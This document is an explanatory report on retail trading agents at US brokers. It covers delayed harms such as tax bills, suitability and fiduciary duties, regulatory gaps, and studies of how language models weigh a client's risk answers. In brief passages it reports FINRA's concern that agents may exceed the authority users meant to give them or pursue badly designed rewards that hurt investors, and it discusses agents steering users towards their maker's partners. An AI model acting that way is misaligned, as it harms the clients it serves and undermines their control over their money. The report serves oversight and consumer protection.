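# Auditing and constraining AI agents whose actions cause harm only later

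## How an agent's action can cause harm later

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. The platform is the company whose systems the agent uses to act, such as a broker, a bank or a payment firm. A consequential action changes someone's money, rights or obligations, as a trade, a payment or a loan decision does. Much of what agents do, such as summarising a news story, is not consequential. Delayed harm is damage that occurs, or becomes visible, well after the action that caused it. It is hard to guard against because there may be no sign of a problem when the agent acts.

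### What trading agents can now do

The clearest examples in 2026 came from retail brokers. Public, a US brokerage app, began rolling out trading agents in March and opened them to all users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to external services. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and transfers money into it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can then read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in the separate one. The customer can also let it place orders without asking for approval.

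Customers give their instructions in plain English, and the instructions can be loose. In one of Robinhood's examples, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Unlike a conventional standing order, which fixes the share, the price and the amount, this instruction leaves the agent to decide which companies to buy, how much of each and when.

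Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts of this sort, and agents were using the firm's tools almost 30 million times a day, or nearly 200 times per account. Each use may be only a price check rather than a trade. The company then announced a version inside its own app for people with no technical skill. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. They can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight if the customer chooses.

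Other brokers give a client's AI different amounts of freedom to trade. Interactive Brokers announced a service in October that lets the AI submit orders for shares and options from a separate partition of the account, without the client approving each one. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* describes a more cautious pilot, in which the AI can prepare and place trades but the client stays involved. All of these trades are consequential, and under the less cautious arrangements nobody reviews each one before it happens.

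### Three kinds of delay

A hypothetical client is 61 and single, and has $200,000 invested, of which she will need $60,000 in 18 months. When asked about her attitude to risk, she calls herself "aggressive". In June 2026 she moves the whole $200,000 into an agent's account and turns off trade approvals.

Some harm occurs long after the agent acts. Suppose an agent puts all of a client's $200,000 into shares, and 18 months later the market is 40% lower. She has $120,000, withdraws the $60,000 she needs and keeps $60,000 invested. If the market then recovers fully, she ends with $100,000. Had the agent held $60,000 in cash from the start, she could have withdrawn that instead, and the other $140,000 would have fallen to $84,000 and recovered to $140,000. These sums ignore interest, dividends and tax. The agent made the choice on its first day that later left her $40,000 worse off, but her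 account may have looked healthy for most of the time since.

In other cases the damage is done within seconds and nobody notices at the time. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has warned that agents could leak sensitive data by accident, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. If the client's agent includes her account number in a query to an outside data service, the number leaks immediately, but she may not find out until a stranger uses it the following year. This delay between an action and the moment someone responsible learns that it was harmful or forbidden is called the detection lag.

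The delay before harm can also be close to zero. Finder describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee built in February 2026, gave $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it made a serious but conspicuous error when it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account.

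Harm may also build up from actions that are each acceptable alone. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. If the invented client's agent buys $1,000 each time instead, each purchase is half a percent of her money. Buying on a dip is ordinary, so a reviewer who checks the orders one at a time will approve them all. But after sixty such days, the agent has put $60,000, nearly a third of what she started with, into one company whose price keeps dropping.

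A rule that sounds prudent can also cause harm later. One example from Interactive Brokers is to trim any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. In a $200,000 account, each trim sells about $4,000 of a holding that has done well. This keeps the portfolio balanced, but in a taxable account each sale may also add a little to the tax bill due the next spring.

### The client's tax bill

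Tax is the clearest example of harm that comes later, because anyone can calculate the amount in advance. Suppose the client asks for a mean-reversion strategy, another use that Robinhood suggested at the May launch. The agent buys shares that look oversold and sells them when the price recovers. By the end of December 2026 it has realised $50,000 of gains, meaning that it has sold shares at that much profit. In the new year the strategy stops working, and by March the agent has realised $50,000 of losses.

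| | Account | Tax owed on 2026 gains | Account less tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| End of December 2026 | $250,000 | $12,000 | $238,000 |
| March 2027 | $200,000 | $12,000 | $188,000 |

The account is back where it started and she owes $12,000, a fifth of the cash she will need at the end of 2027.

According to *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*, from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a gain on an asset held for one year or less is short-term, and net short-term gains are taxed at the same graduated rates as ordinary income. The $12,000 bill assumes a rate of 24%. For 2026, that rate applies to a single person's income between $105,700 and $201,775 (IRS, 2025), so it covers the whole $50,000 gain if her other taxable income is between $105,700 and $151,775. State tax would be extra. She may have to pay some of the tax before spring, since the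 IRS notes that a taxable gain can require estimated payments.

The other rule limits when a loss can offset a gain. Gains and losses cancel freely within one tax year, so if the agent had lost the $50,000 by 31 December, she would have owed nothing. But under the Internal Revenue Code's *Limitation on capital losses* and the section that follows it, an individual carries an unused loss forward to the next year and generally not back to the previous one. A corporation may carry a loss back three years, but an individual may do so only for a special class of contracts, which includes regulated futures but not ordinary shares, and only against earlier gains on the same class. The March loss therefore cannot offset the 2026 gains.

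The loss still has some value. It first cancels any gains she makes in 2027. If it exceeds them, she may deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from her other income that year ($1,500 for a married person who files separately) and carry the rest forward. With no further gains, she would deduct $3,000 a year from 2027 to 2042 and the last $2,000 in 2043, when she would be 78. At 24%, each full deduction saves her $720. Ignoring inflation, the savings would add up to the same $12,000 over 17 years if her tax rate never fell, but it will probably fall once she retires. So part of the harm is permanent, and the tax savings that offset the rest come slowly and too late to help her in the spring of 2027. Gains of $50,000 later in 2027 would help a great deal because they would use up the loss at once, but an agent that chases them with money she needs by December makes her position worse.

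### Why delay weakens oversight

An agent can repeat an error for as long as nobody notices it. If it makes one unsuitable trade each trading day and the client checks the account once a quarter, she will find about 63 of them at her first check. An agent's error can also affect more accounts than a human adviser's would, because many customers use the same few models. If one of those models interprets the word "aggressive" too strongly, it may affect trades for thousands of people before the first of them complains.

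The evidence may be gone by the time someone asks questions. To explain an August trade the following April, a reviewer needs the prices and news that the agent read, the instruction in force that day and the version of the model that ran. But publishers edit web pages, and AI companies retire models. The evidence may also be split between companies, with the order in the broker's records and the agent's reasoning, if anyone kept it, held elsewhere. Robinhood says that its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. It also says that data shared with an outside AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms.

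A bad decision can look good for months. At the end of December the client sees $250,000 on her screen, a gain of 25% in half a year. She has no reason to look more closely at what the agent is doing and some reason to give it more freedom. Yet the problem is still easy to fix at this point. She could move $12,000 into cash for the tax. She could also have the agent sell any shares that are at a loss, so that the losses offset the year's gains. After 31 December, selling at a loss can no longer reduce the 2026 tax bill, and by March she has lost the profit she would have used to pay it.

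### Judging a decision and judging its result

We cannot tell from the March balance whether the agent was wrong or unlucky, because the balance shows only how things turned out. To judge the decision, we have to ask whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it acted.

In the client's case the two come apart. At the end of December the size of the gains was known, and so, near enough, were her tax rate and the date of her $60,000 expense. The direction of the market in the new year was not. On those facts it was a poor decision to leave the $12,000 that she owed in volatile shares, and it would have been a poor decision even if the shares had gone on rising and she had paid the tax without noticing it. The trading losses are a separate matter. A strategy can be sensible for some investor and still lose 20% in a quarter, so the loss alone is not proof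 of a fault. (Whether any strategy of this sort was sensible for her is another question, and the answer looks doubtful.)

It is just as common for a good decision to look bad afterwards. A careful agent might put a client's $60,000 into Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) that mature just before she needs the cash. If shares then rise by 30%, she has up to $18,000 less than if the agent had bought shares. She may be annoyed, but the decision was still right because she could not have afforded the loss if shares had fallen.

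A reviewer can judge a decision on the day the agent makes it, but the result may take 18 months to arrive and may not be very informative even then, since returns are slow evidence. Judging decisions is thus the main way to shorten the detection lag, but it requires a record of what the agent knew at the time. Without that record, every loss looks like negligence in hindsight. Results still matter because the client lives on them and because they sometimes expose a fault that no reviewer had thought to look for.

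Before an agent trades, the people and firms that deploy it have to decide who owes the client which duties, test whether the agent's choices suit the client, limit what the agent may do, and make sure those limits hold over long tasks. Once it is trading, they have to record its actions, audit the record against the rules, watch for harm that appears late, and be ready to stop the agent and repair the damage.

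## Who owes a duty to the client

When the 61-year-old client turned off trade approvals, she may have assumed that someone else would check whether the agent's trades made sense for her. Whether anyone had to check depends mostly on who supplied the agent. If her broker's own software recommended the shares, the broker owed her a duty under US law. If she connected an outside agent to an account she directs herself, quite possibly nobody owed her such a duty.

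The two most important duties here are suitability and loyalty. Suitability requires a recommendation or trade to fit the client's circumstances, judged by what the firm knew or should have known at the time. Loyalty requires the firm to put the client's interests before its own. A firm can breach either duty without breaching the other. For example, an agent may invest money a client needs for next year's rent in volatile shares, even though its maker has no conflict of interest. Another agent may steer clients towards a fund because the fund pays its maker a commission, even if the fund suits them.

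### What the existing rules require

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* is the most detailed suitability standard for US brokers. It requires a broker who recommends a transaction or an investment strategy to have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer. The broker must also make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's age, other investments, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. The obligation has three parts.

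Reasonable-basis suitability requires that a recommendation suit at least some investors and that the broker understand its risks and rewards. A broker that recommends a strategy it does not understand breaks the rule even if the strategy proves harmless. A firm whose model creates a new strategy for each customer could find this rule hard to follow.

Customer-specific suitability means the recommendation must also suit this particular customer. Our client called herself "aggressive", but that describes only her risk tolerance. Her profile also includes her age, her tax position and the $60,000 she needs in 18 months, which are all reasons not to put the whole $200,000 into shares.

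Quantitative suitability requires that a series of recommended trades not be excessive when taken together, even if each is suitable alone. FINRA sets no single test but mentions turnover, costs relative to account size, and frequent buying and selling of the same holdings. A mean-reversion strategy like the client's would need this check. In FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012), this part of the rule covered only brokers who controlled the account. The current text has no such condition, so it also covers a broker's agent that suggests one trade after another and waits for the customer to accept each.

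A broker also may not recommend that a customer keep buying a security unless it reasonably believes the customer can afford the commitment. A broker's agent that recommended a standing instruction to buy $1,000 of a stock after every 2% drop could easily break this rule, because nobody would know the total cost in advance.

Rule 2111 no longer covers most recommendations to individuals. Since June 2020, brokers' recommendations to individuals have been governed by Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of securities markets. It keeps close equivalents of Rule 2111's three parts and adds that the broker may not place its own interests ahead of the customer's. Rule 2111 still applies to companies and other institutions. A broker can skip the customer-specific check for an institution that is able to evaluate risks independently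 and confirms that it is doing so. If the institution has delegated its decisions to an agent, such as an investment adviser, the broker must apply those conditions to the agent. The rule's drafters probably never expected this to apply to software, but if a company delegated its trading to an AI agent, its broker would have to decide whether a language model can evaluate risks independently.

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers owe clients a broader obligation, a fiduciary duty that combines a duty of care with a duty of loyalty. The Act generally treats anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay as an adviser. The adviser and client can agree on the duty's scope but cannot waive it altogether. *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting*, by the law firm Dechert, reports an SEC official's view that advisers need not vote all of their clients'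 shares and may define the relationship accordingly.

The EU directive MiFID II requires a firm to assess suitability when it gives personal investment advice or manages a portfolio. An implementing regulation adds that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment. The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, is wider. It requires regulated firms that serve retail customers to avoid causing foreseeable harm, whether or not they give advice. A firm does not breach the duty merely because shares fall, if it reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted that risk.

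| Duty | Trigger | Who owes it | After the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | A recommendation outside Regulation Best Interest | The broker and its staff | Ends, but explicit advice to hold counts as a new recommendation |
| Regulation Best Interest | A recommendation to an individual | The broker and its staff | Ends, unless the broker agreed to monitor the account |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | Advice about securities, as a business and for pay | The investment adviser | Continues through the relationship, within the agreed scope |
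| MiFID II suitability | Personal advice or portfolio management | The investment firm | Continues for managed portfolios; after one-off advice, only if the firm agreed to periodic reviews |
| UK Consumer Duty | Serving retail customers | Regulated firms that can materially influence the outcome | Continues while the customer holds the product |

The last column matters most for delayed harm. At the end of December, the client could still have prepared for her tax bill. A broker that made a sound recommendation in June and never agreed to monitor the account would not have had to warn her. An adviser managing her money would have had to consider the problem, unless their agreement excluded tax.

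### When a firm supplies the agent

If the client asks her broker's own agent what to buy, and the agent reads her holdings and names five companies, its answer looks very much like a recommendation. If it is one, Regulation Best Interest applies to the broker. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and treats it as a question of facts and circumstances. Under its guidance, a message is more likely to count as one if the firm has tailored it to one customer.

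Brokers try to keep such tools from being treated as making recommendations. Robinhood's *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* covers an assistant that can give customers information and start some transactions for them, and it has a section headed "Not Investment Advice; No Recommendations". But Rule 2111 forbids brokers to disclaim their suitability responsibilities, and the Securities Exchange Act, under which the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, voids any agreement to waive compliance with rules made under it. So if an assistant does make recommendations, the broker owes the duty whatever the disclosure says or the customer has signed.

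Some evidence suggests that customers act on what these tools tell them. According to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025), Public found that almost half of the conversations with its AI research assistant led to a transaction within 24 hours. Many of those customers may have planned to trade anyway, so the figure does not prove that the assistant persuaded them. But Public hoped its AI features would bring in more trades. A broker that wants more trades has a conflict of interest if its agent decides how often a customer should trade.

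If the firm's agent chooses and places trades without asking the client, the firm will usually owe the client an adviser's duty, which is stronger than a broker's. A broker can stay outside the Advisers Act only if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for that advice. The SEC has interpreted "solely incidental" to exclude unlimited discretion over a client's account. Robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by algorithm, already register as investment advisers. One of them is a Robinhood affiliate, registered with the SEC, that manages portfolios under the name Robinhood Strategies. Robinhood's customers can therefore have software invest for them either under a fiduciary duty or in an agentic account that the company classes as self-directed.

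FINRA has so far applied its existing rules to firms' agents and written no new ones. Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, lists "trade execution agents" among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he explains that such agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their reasoning may be hard to trace. A badly designed reward could also lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, reminds brokers that they must have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and suggests they consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its actions. These suggestions concern agents that brokers use themselves, and give little guidance on what a broker owes a customer who uses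 her own agent.

SEC officials have taken a similar position with advisers. In January 2026 Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, encouraged advisers to consider AI for help with proxy votes, but said that models which can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). A month later he acknowledged that it was still unsettled whether some AI tools count as investment advice or require registration (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026). In October the division's director told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", because guidance might come too late and cover too little (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026). It is reasonable to expect advisers to act without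 guidance, since they already owe a fiduciary duty, but this does not help a client whose agent comes from a company that has never registered as an adviser.

### When the client brings her own agent

Suppose instead that the client connects a general-purpose AI model to her agentic account and asks it to build a portfolio. The broker has not recommended anything, so neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest requires it to check whether the trades suit her. The AI developer is probably not registered as an adviser and may argue that it is selling software. The model is not a legal person, so it cannot owe her a duty. The same trade, with the same loss to the same client, may therefore break no suitability rule, even though it would have been a breach if the broker had recommended it.

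The broker must still keep records, protect the client's data and seek the best reasonably available terms when it executes her orders. None of these duties requires it to ask whether she should be fully invested in shares when she needs $60,000 in 18 months.

European rules leave much the same gap. For orders without advice, MiFID II has a narrower test of whether the customer understands the product, and firms can skip even that for simple products, such as listed shares, that the customer asks to buy. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* compares self-built agents with a service the Swedish broker Avanza launched in August, in which an algorithm picks shares for private-banking clients for 0.55% to 0.85% a year. Avanza is licensed and must assess suitability and handle complaints. A saver who builds her own agent loses these protections, and the Swedish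 regulator has warned that public AI tools have no obligation to act in her best interest. At Avanza's rates, having a responsible firm manage $200,000 would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,700 a year.

The UK's Consumer Duty may go further, because a broker owes it even if it has given no advice. A UK broker that knew customers with urgent cash needs were regularly handing everything to agents would find it hard to call the resulting harm unforeseeable. The duty would not apply to an AI developer that the UK regulator does not authorise.

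### The brokers' case

Brokers argue that the customer directs the tool, and for some products this is plainly true. Public turns a customer's instructions into screens that she must review and confirm before anything runs. The agent then carries out the confirmed transactions on a schedule or when conditions are met. In its launch announcement, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, Public promised that the agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". On this description, the agent is a standing order that customers can write in plain English, so it makes sense for Public's terms to hold them solely responsible for their investment decisions.

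SoFi and Coinbase also leave the important choices to the customer. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can test on past data before activating them. Coinbase has the customer limit trade size and spending, and compares the arrangement to handing over a gift card. A spending limit is weaker evidence than a trading rule that the customer directs the trades, because someone who gives a gift card does not choose what the recipient buys.

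Robinhood allows the loosest instructions and makes the broadest disclaimer. It tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood adds that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit third-party agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders.

There is a good argument that a self-directed broker should not have to answer for trades that come from a customer's outside AI agent. Such brokers have never had to ask whether a customer got an idea from a newsletter, a relative or a spreadsheet before executing an order. A broker also cannot see everything the customer told the agent, so it may be unable to judge whether a trade fits her plans. If the law made brokers answer for every outside tool, many would block such tools or charge for reviewing them, and careful customers would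 lose a cheap way to automate sensible tasks like rebalancing.

The argument depends on the customer making the investment decision. One way to test this is to ask whether she could have predicted the order from her instruction. She could if she told the agent to buy $100 of a particular share whenever it fell by 2%, but not if she asked for little-known companies in the AI supply chain. In the second case she chose only the theme, and the agent made the investment decisions in the ordinary sense. Robinhood can make her responsible for those decisions by contract, but she still didn't make them. Robinhood didn't necessarily make them either, which is why the gap is hard to close with the existing rules.

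Other agents run inside the broker's own app. Before Robinhood released its in-app agent, employees who tested it had to accept the company's *AI Agent Agreement*. There Robinhood called the agent a "first-party experience" that ran on another company's model. Robinhood supplied the tools, the built-in skills, the interface and the connection to its trading system, and it kept a record of the conversations. But it stated that it did not author or endorse the agent's responses, that the agent was not an investment adviser, and that the user was solely responsible for determining suitability. Those terms were for employees, and customers' terms may differ.

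We find the "customer's own tool" argument much less convincing here. The broker selected the models, built most of the system around them and can see what the customer asked for. Buying the language model from another company should not matter much, just as a robo-adviser would not escape its duties by licensing its software from someone else. Robinhood's best reply is that the customer still sets the strategy and that trade approvals are on by default. That reply is weaker when the customer has given a vague instruction and turned the approvals off.

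### What Congress asked the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman (Foster and Sherman 2026). They asked whether a customer's decision to use a third-party AI agent limits or removes any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the people who provide or control agents would have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. They pointed out that AI firms have operated largely outside securities regulation, and that a model's training data may favour certain companies or products.

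The members encouraged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, and asked for a reply by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public answer by 13 August, though the SEC may have replied privately. The members are in the minority party and cannot compel an answer, and agencies often respond to such letters late or not at all.

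Atkins had already given a partial answer in a speech in May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, when he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was giving his own views, which do not bind the SEC. His statement covers a broker's own agent fairly well, but as elmerdata.ai notes, it is unclear who "deploys" an agent when a developer supplies the model, a broker supplies the account and a customer connects the two.

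In *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell consider it unsettled whether an autonomous system that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool to customers. They also doubt that the legal definition of a "broker", though broad, clearly covers a company that builds the pathway through which an agent trades. They expect the SEC to settle these questions case by case through enforcement, with litigation that could last for years.

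A developer could argue that it sells a general-purpose product to everyone, as a newsletter publisher does. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters do not have to register as advisers. But an agent that reads a client's holdings and selects shares for her gives much more personal advice than a newsletter does. A developer that markets its agent for this purpose and charges for it would have a weaker defence than one whose customers discovered on their own that it could trade.

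### Whether a duty of loyalty would fill the gap

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want Congress to impose a new duty instead of waiting for courts to extend existing ones. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, they argue that developers of consumer agents, and the deployers that provide those agents to users, should owe users a duty of loyalty. They would start with fields such as finance and healthcare, where fiduciary duties are already common.

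They argue that disclosure alone is not enough because the user cannot see the options that an agent passed over. If an AI travel agent books an expensive hotel owned by its developer's partner, the user may never learn about a cheaper and better one nearby. Ordinary agency law probably does not help either. It treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and it is unlikely to make the developer the user's legal agent, because a legal principal must have direct control over what the agent does. They conclude that the duty would have to come from a statute or regulation and should cover only what the user has delegated.

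The proposal has four main requirements. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also have to get the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

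This would deal with cases where, for example, a broker that profits from trading volume makes its agent slightly too eager to trade. No single customer would be likely to notice, and few would sue because each would lose only a little. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore do not want to rely on private lawsuits, and also propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

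But most of the harm to our client did not come from disloyalty. Nobody gained from leaving her tax money in volatile shares or from taking the word "aggressive" too literally, and an agent whose maker had no conflicts of interest could have done both. To prevent this kind of harm, the law would also need a duty of care, requiring someone to make a competent effort to find out what the client needs and act on it. The consent requirement might have helped her, depending on how legislators defined a high-stakes action. Covering every trade would rule out the overnight trading that brokers now promote, but if the requirement covered only large trades, she could still have gradually gotten into trouble through $1,000 purchases.

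Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he proposed in June 2026, has a similar limitation. As Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, the bill would prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider at the user's expense. That ban would be worth having, but a provider could comply with it fully and still offer an agent that makes unsuitable trades. Providers of agents would also register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke, though the draft does not require registered providers to adopt them. In August the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects in the Senate.

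A firm that deploys an agent does not have to wait for any of this. It can require every trade to meet the suitability standard as if the firm had recommended it, and write that requirement into the mandate, the document that states the agent's purpose, permitted actions and limits. It can also name the person who answers for the agent and set dates for reviewing the client's circumstances, including one before the tax year ends. A client who connects her own agent has fewer options. She can tell the model to act as her fiduciary, but its developer has not agreed to be one, so the instruction may improve the model's behaviour without giving her any legal claim. She should assume that nobody else is checking whether the trades suit her. If she wants somebody to be responsible for that, she is better off with a managed account.

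## Testing whether the agent's choices suit the client

A firm that wants its agent to meet the suitability standard should test the agent before giving it control of any money. The firm can describe a made-up client and see what the agent buys, but there is no single right portfolio to compare the result with. Two competent advisers could invest a 61-year-old's $200,000 quite differently, depending on what they expect from shares and bonds, and both could defend their choice.

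Competent advisers would agree that certain facts should change a client's portfolio. A client who needs $60,000 in 18 months should hold more cash than an otherwise identical client who needs nothing for ten years. So a tester can change one fact, keep the others fixed, and check whether the agent's choices change in the right direction and by enough. This is called input-sensitivity testing. The client profile that FINRA requires brokers to ask about, which includes tax status and liquidity needs, is a convenient list of facts to change.

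Reviewing portfolios one at a time will not reveal an agent that ignores differences between clients. If an agent puts 60% of every client's money into shares, many of those clients will have reasonable portfolios, and the agent can write each of them a persuasive explanation.

### How much one answer decides

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models use a client's whole profile when recommending investments. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, investment timeline and risk tolerance. They varied these facts almost independently of one another, so that older clients, for example, were no richer on average than younger ones. This let them separate the effect of each fact.

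Each model received one client at a time and a menu of 20 products, from savings accounts to growth stocks and cryptocurrency. It had to pick products, give each a percentage and explain its reasons. The models were GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, all made by OpenAI.

To find out which facts drove the answers, Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each class they trained a surrogate, a simpler statistical model that predicts the percentage a client will get from the facts in the profile. The surrogate was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) or a ridge regression, whichever predicted better. They then worked out each fact's share of the predictive weight, with the shares adding up to 1, and combined the shares into a measure of feature concentration, or FC:

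FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ is the first fact's share and k is the number of facts. FC is 1/k if all facts have equal weight and 1 if a single fact has all the weight. FC means little when the surrogate predicts badly, so auditors have to check the surrogate's fit first.

GPT-4o came close to basing its allocation to shares on one fact, self-reported risk tolerance, which carried 88.2% of the weight. FC was 0.780, almost all of it from that one term (0.882² = 0.778). The surrogate fitted well, accounting for 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's share allocations (R² = 0.88).

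Ross and Lo put the weight of risk tolerance at 57% to 88% across most of the models. In their detailed results for shares, the weight was 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano but slightly below that range for the full GPT-5.4 (55%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (54%). Aggressive clients generally got shares and conservative clients got bonds. Age and investment timeline had a smaller influence, and income had very little. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse".

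Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Ross and Lo cite an earlier study by Fieberg and colleagues, which found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a larger set of models and considered it broadly appropriate, since standard portfolio theory also starts from the investor's attitude to risk. Ross and Lo reply that an adviser must also assess the client's capacity for risk, meaning whether she can afford a loss. The invented client is willing to take risks, but her $60,000 expense limits how much she can afford to lose.

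FC also needs careful interpretation. In GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts, 84% of the weight fell on whether the client had an education goal. Those accounts include a college savings plan, so a good adviser's choices would show the same concentration. Advice can also be bad when FC is low, because a model that gave marital status as much weight as the investment timeline would score well. FC doesn't show direction either, so it could be the same for a model that bought more shares for clients who needed their money sooner. FC is useful for finding suspicious patterns, but a tester still has to check how each fact affects the allocation.

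Ross and Lo also repeated the experiment with web search, which matters because most trading agents read current news and prices. Search improved diversification in all four models, though only slightly in GPT-5.4. But it also made different clients' portfolios more alike in the three GPT-5.4 models. The overlap between pairs of portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0.33 to 0.38 and rose by 0.04 to 0.09. Ross and Lo suggest that search pulls recommendations towards the same currently popular products.

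Adding a search tool reduced the models' reliance on risk tolerance in some cases but not in others. The weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% in GPT-4o's allocation to cash and savings, but rose from 54% to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini's allocation to shares. A firm that adds search to its agent should therefore rerun its suitability tests.

The study is limited because the clients were synthetic, each model answered a single prompt without asking any questions, and all four models came from one company and are no longer its newest. Ross and Lo also don't list a need for cash by a particular date among the facts they varied. The closest is the investment timeline, whose shortest option was one to five years.

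*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers more favourable evidence. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for financial advice, sent the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their lives. The advice would bring most respondents closer to standard economic theory than their actual choices did. Nearly everyone would own diversified share funds, hold fewer shares as they aged past 45, and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30.

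These findings are compatible, because age can move a model's advice in the right direction and still carry much less weight than risk tolerance. The standards also differ, since advice can improve on what people do unaided and still not fit a particular client. Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the advice let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. This can cause harm later, because a portfolio that suits a client at first can become too risky after shares have risen for a few years.

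### The same client, asked twice

An agent that relies heavily on a client's answer to one question needs that answer to be accurate, but people are often inconsistent about their attitude to risk. When a US government survey put the same question to the same households in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different one of the four answers the second time.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used those answers in *Same Person, Different Advice* to test seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For 800 of the real households, they gave each model the household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and 2007 answer to the risk question. Then they sent the same profile with the 2009 answer and compared the percentage in stocks that each model recommended.

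The recommendation moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. On a $200,000 account, a shift of 24 to 35 points is $48,000 to $70,000, about as much as the invented client's whole cash need.

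Telling the models to act as fiduciaries did not help. On 100 of the households, the average movement was 12 to 18 points with the original prompt and 13 to 19 with the fiduciary prompt. A client who gives her own agent the same instruction should not expect it to fix the problem.

Some movement is justified, since a changed answer may reflect a changed attitude. (The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys.) Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much by treating each answer as the person's true attitude plus random noise. If ρ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict, an adviser should discount the unexpected part of an answer to this fraction:

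λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

When the client moves up one level on the questionnaire, the adviser should move its estimate of her attitude by about a third of a level. By this standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

That figure depends on several assumptions, including that differences between the two answers are noise. If the true reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly on target and the other six would overreact by 30% to 50%. The researchers have not seen a reliability as high as 0.8 for any single question of this kind. The 10-to-16-point movement does not depend on these assumptions, and it was similar in a second group of people who answered six months apart with no crisis in between.

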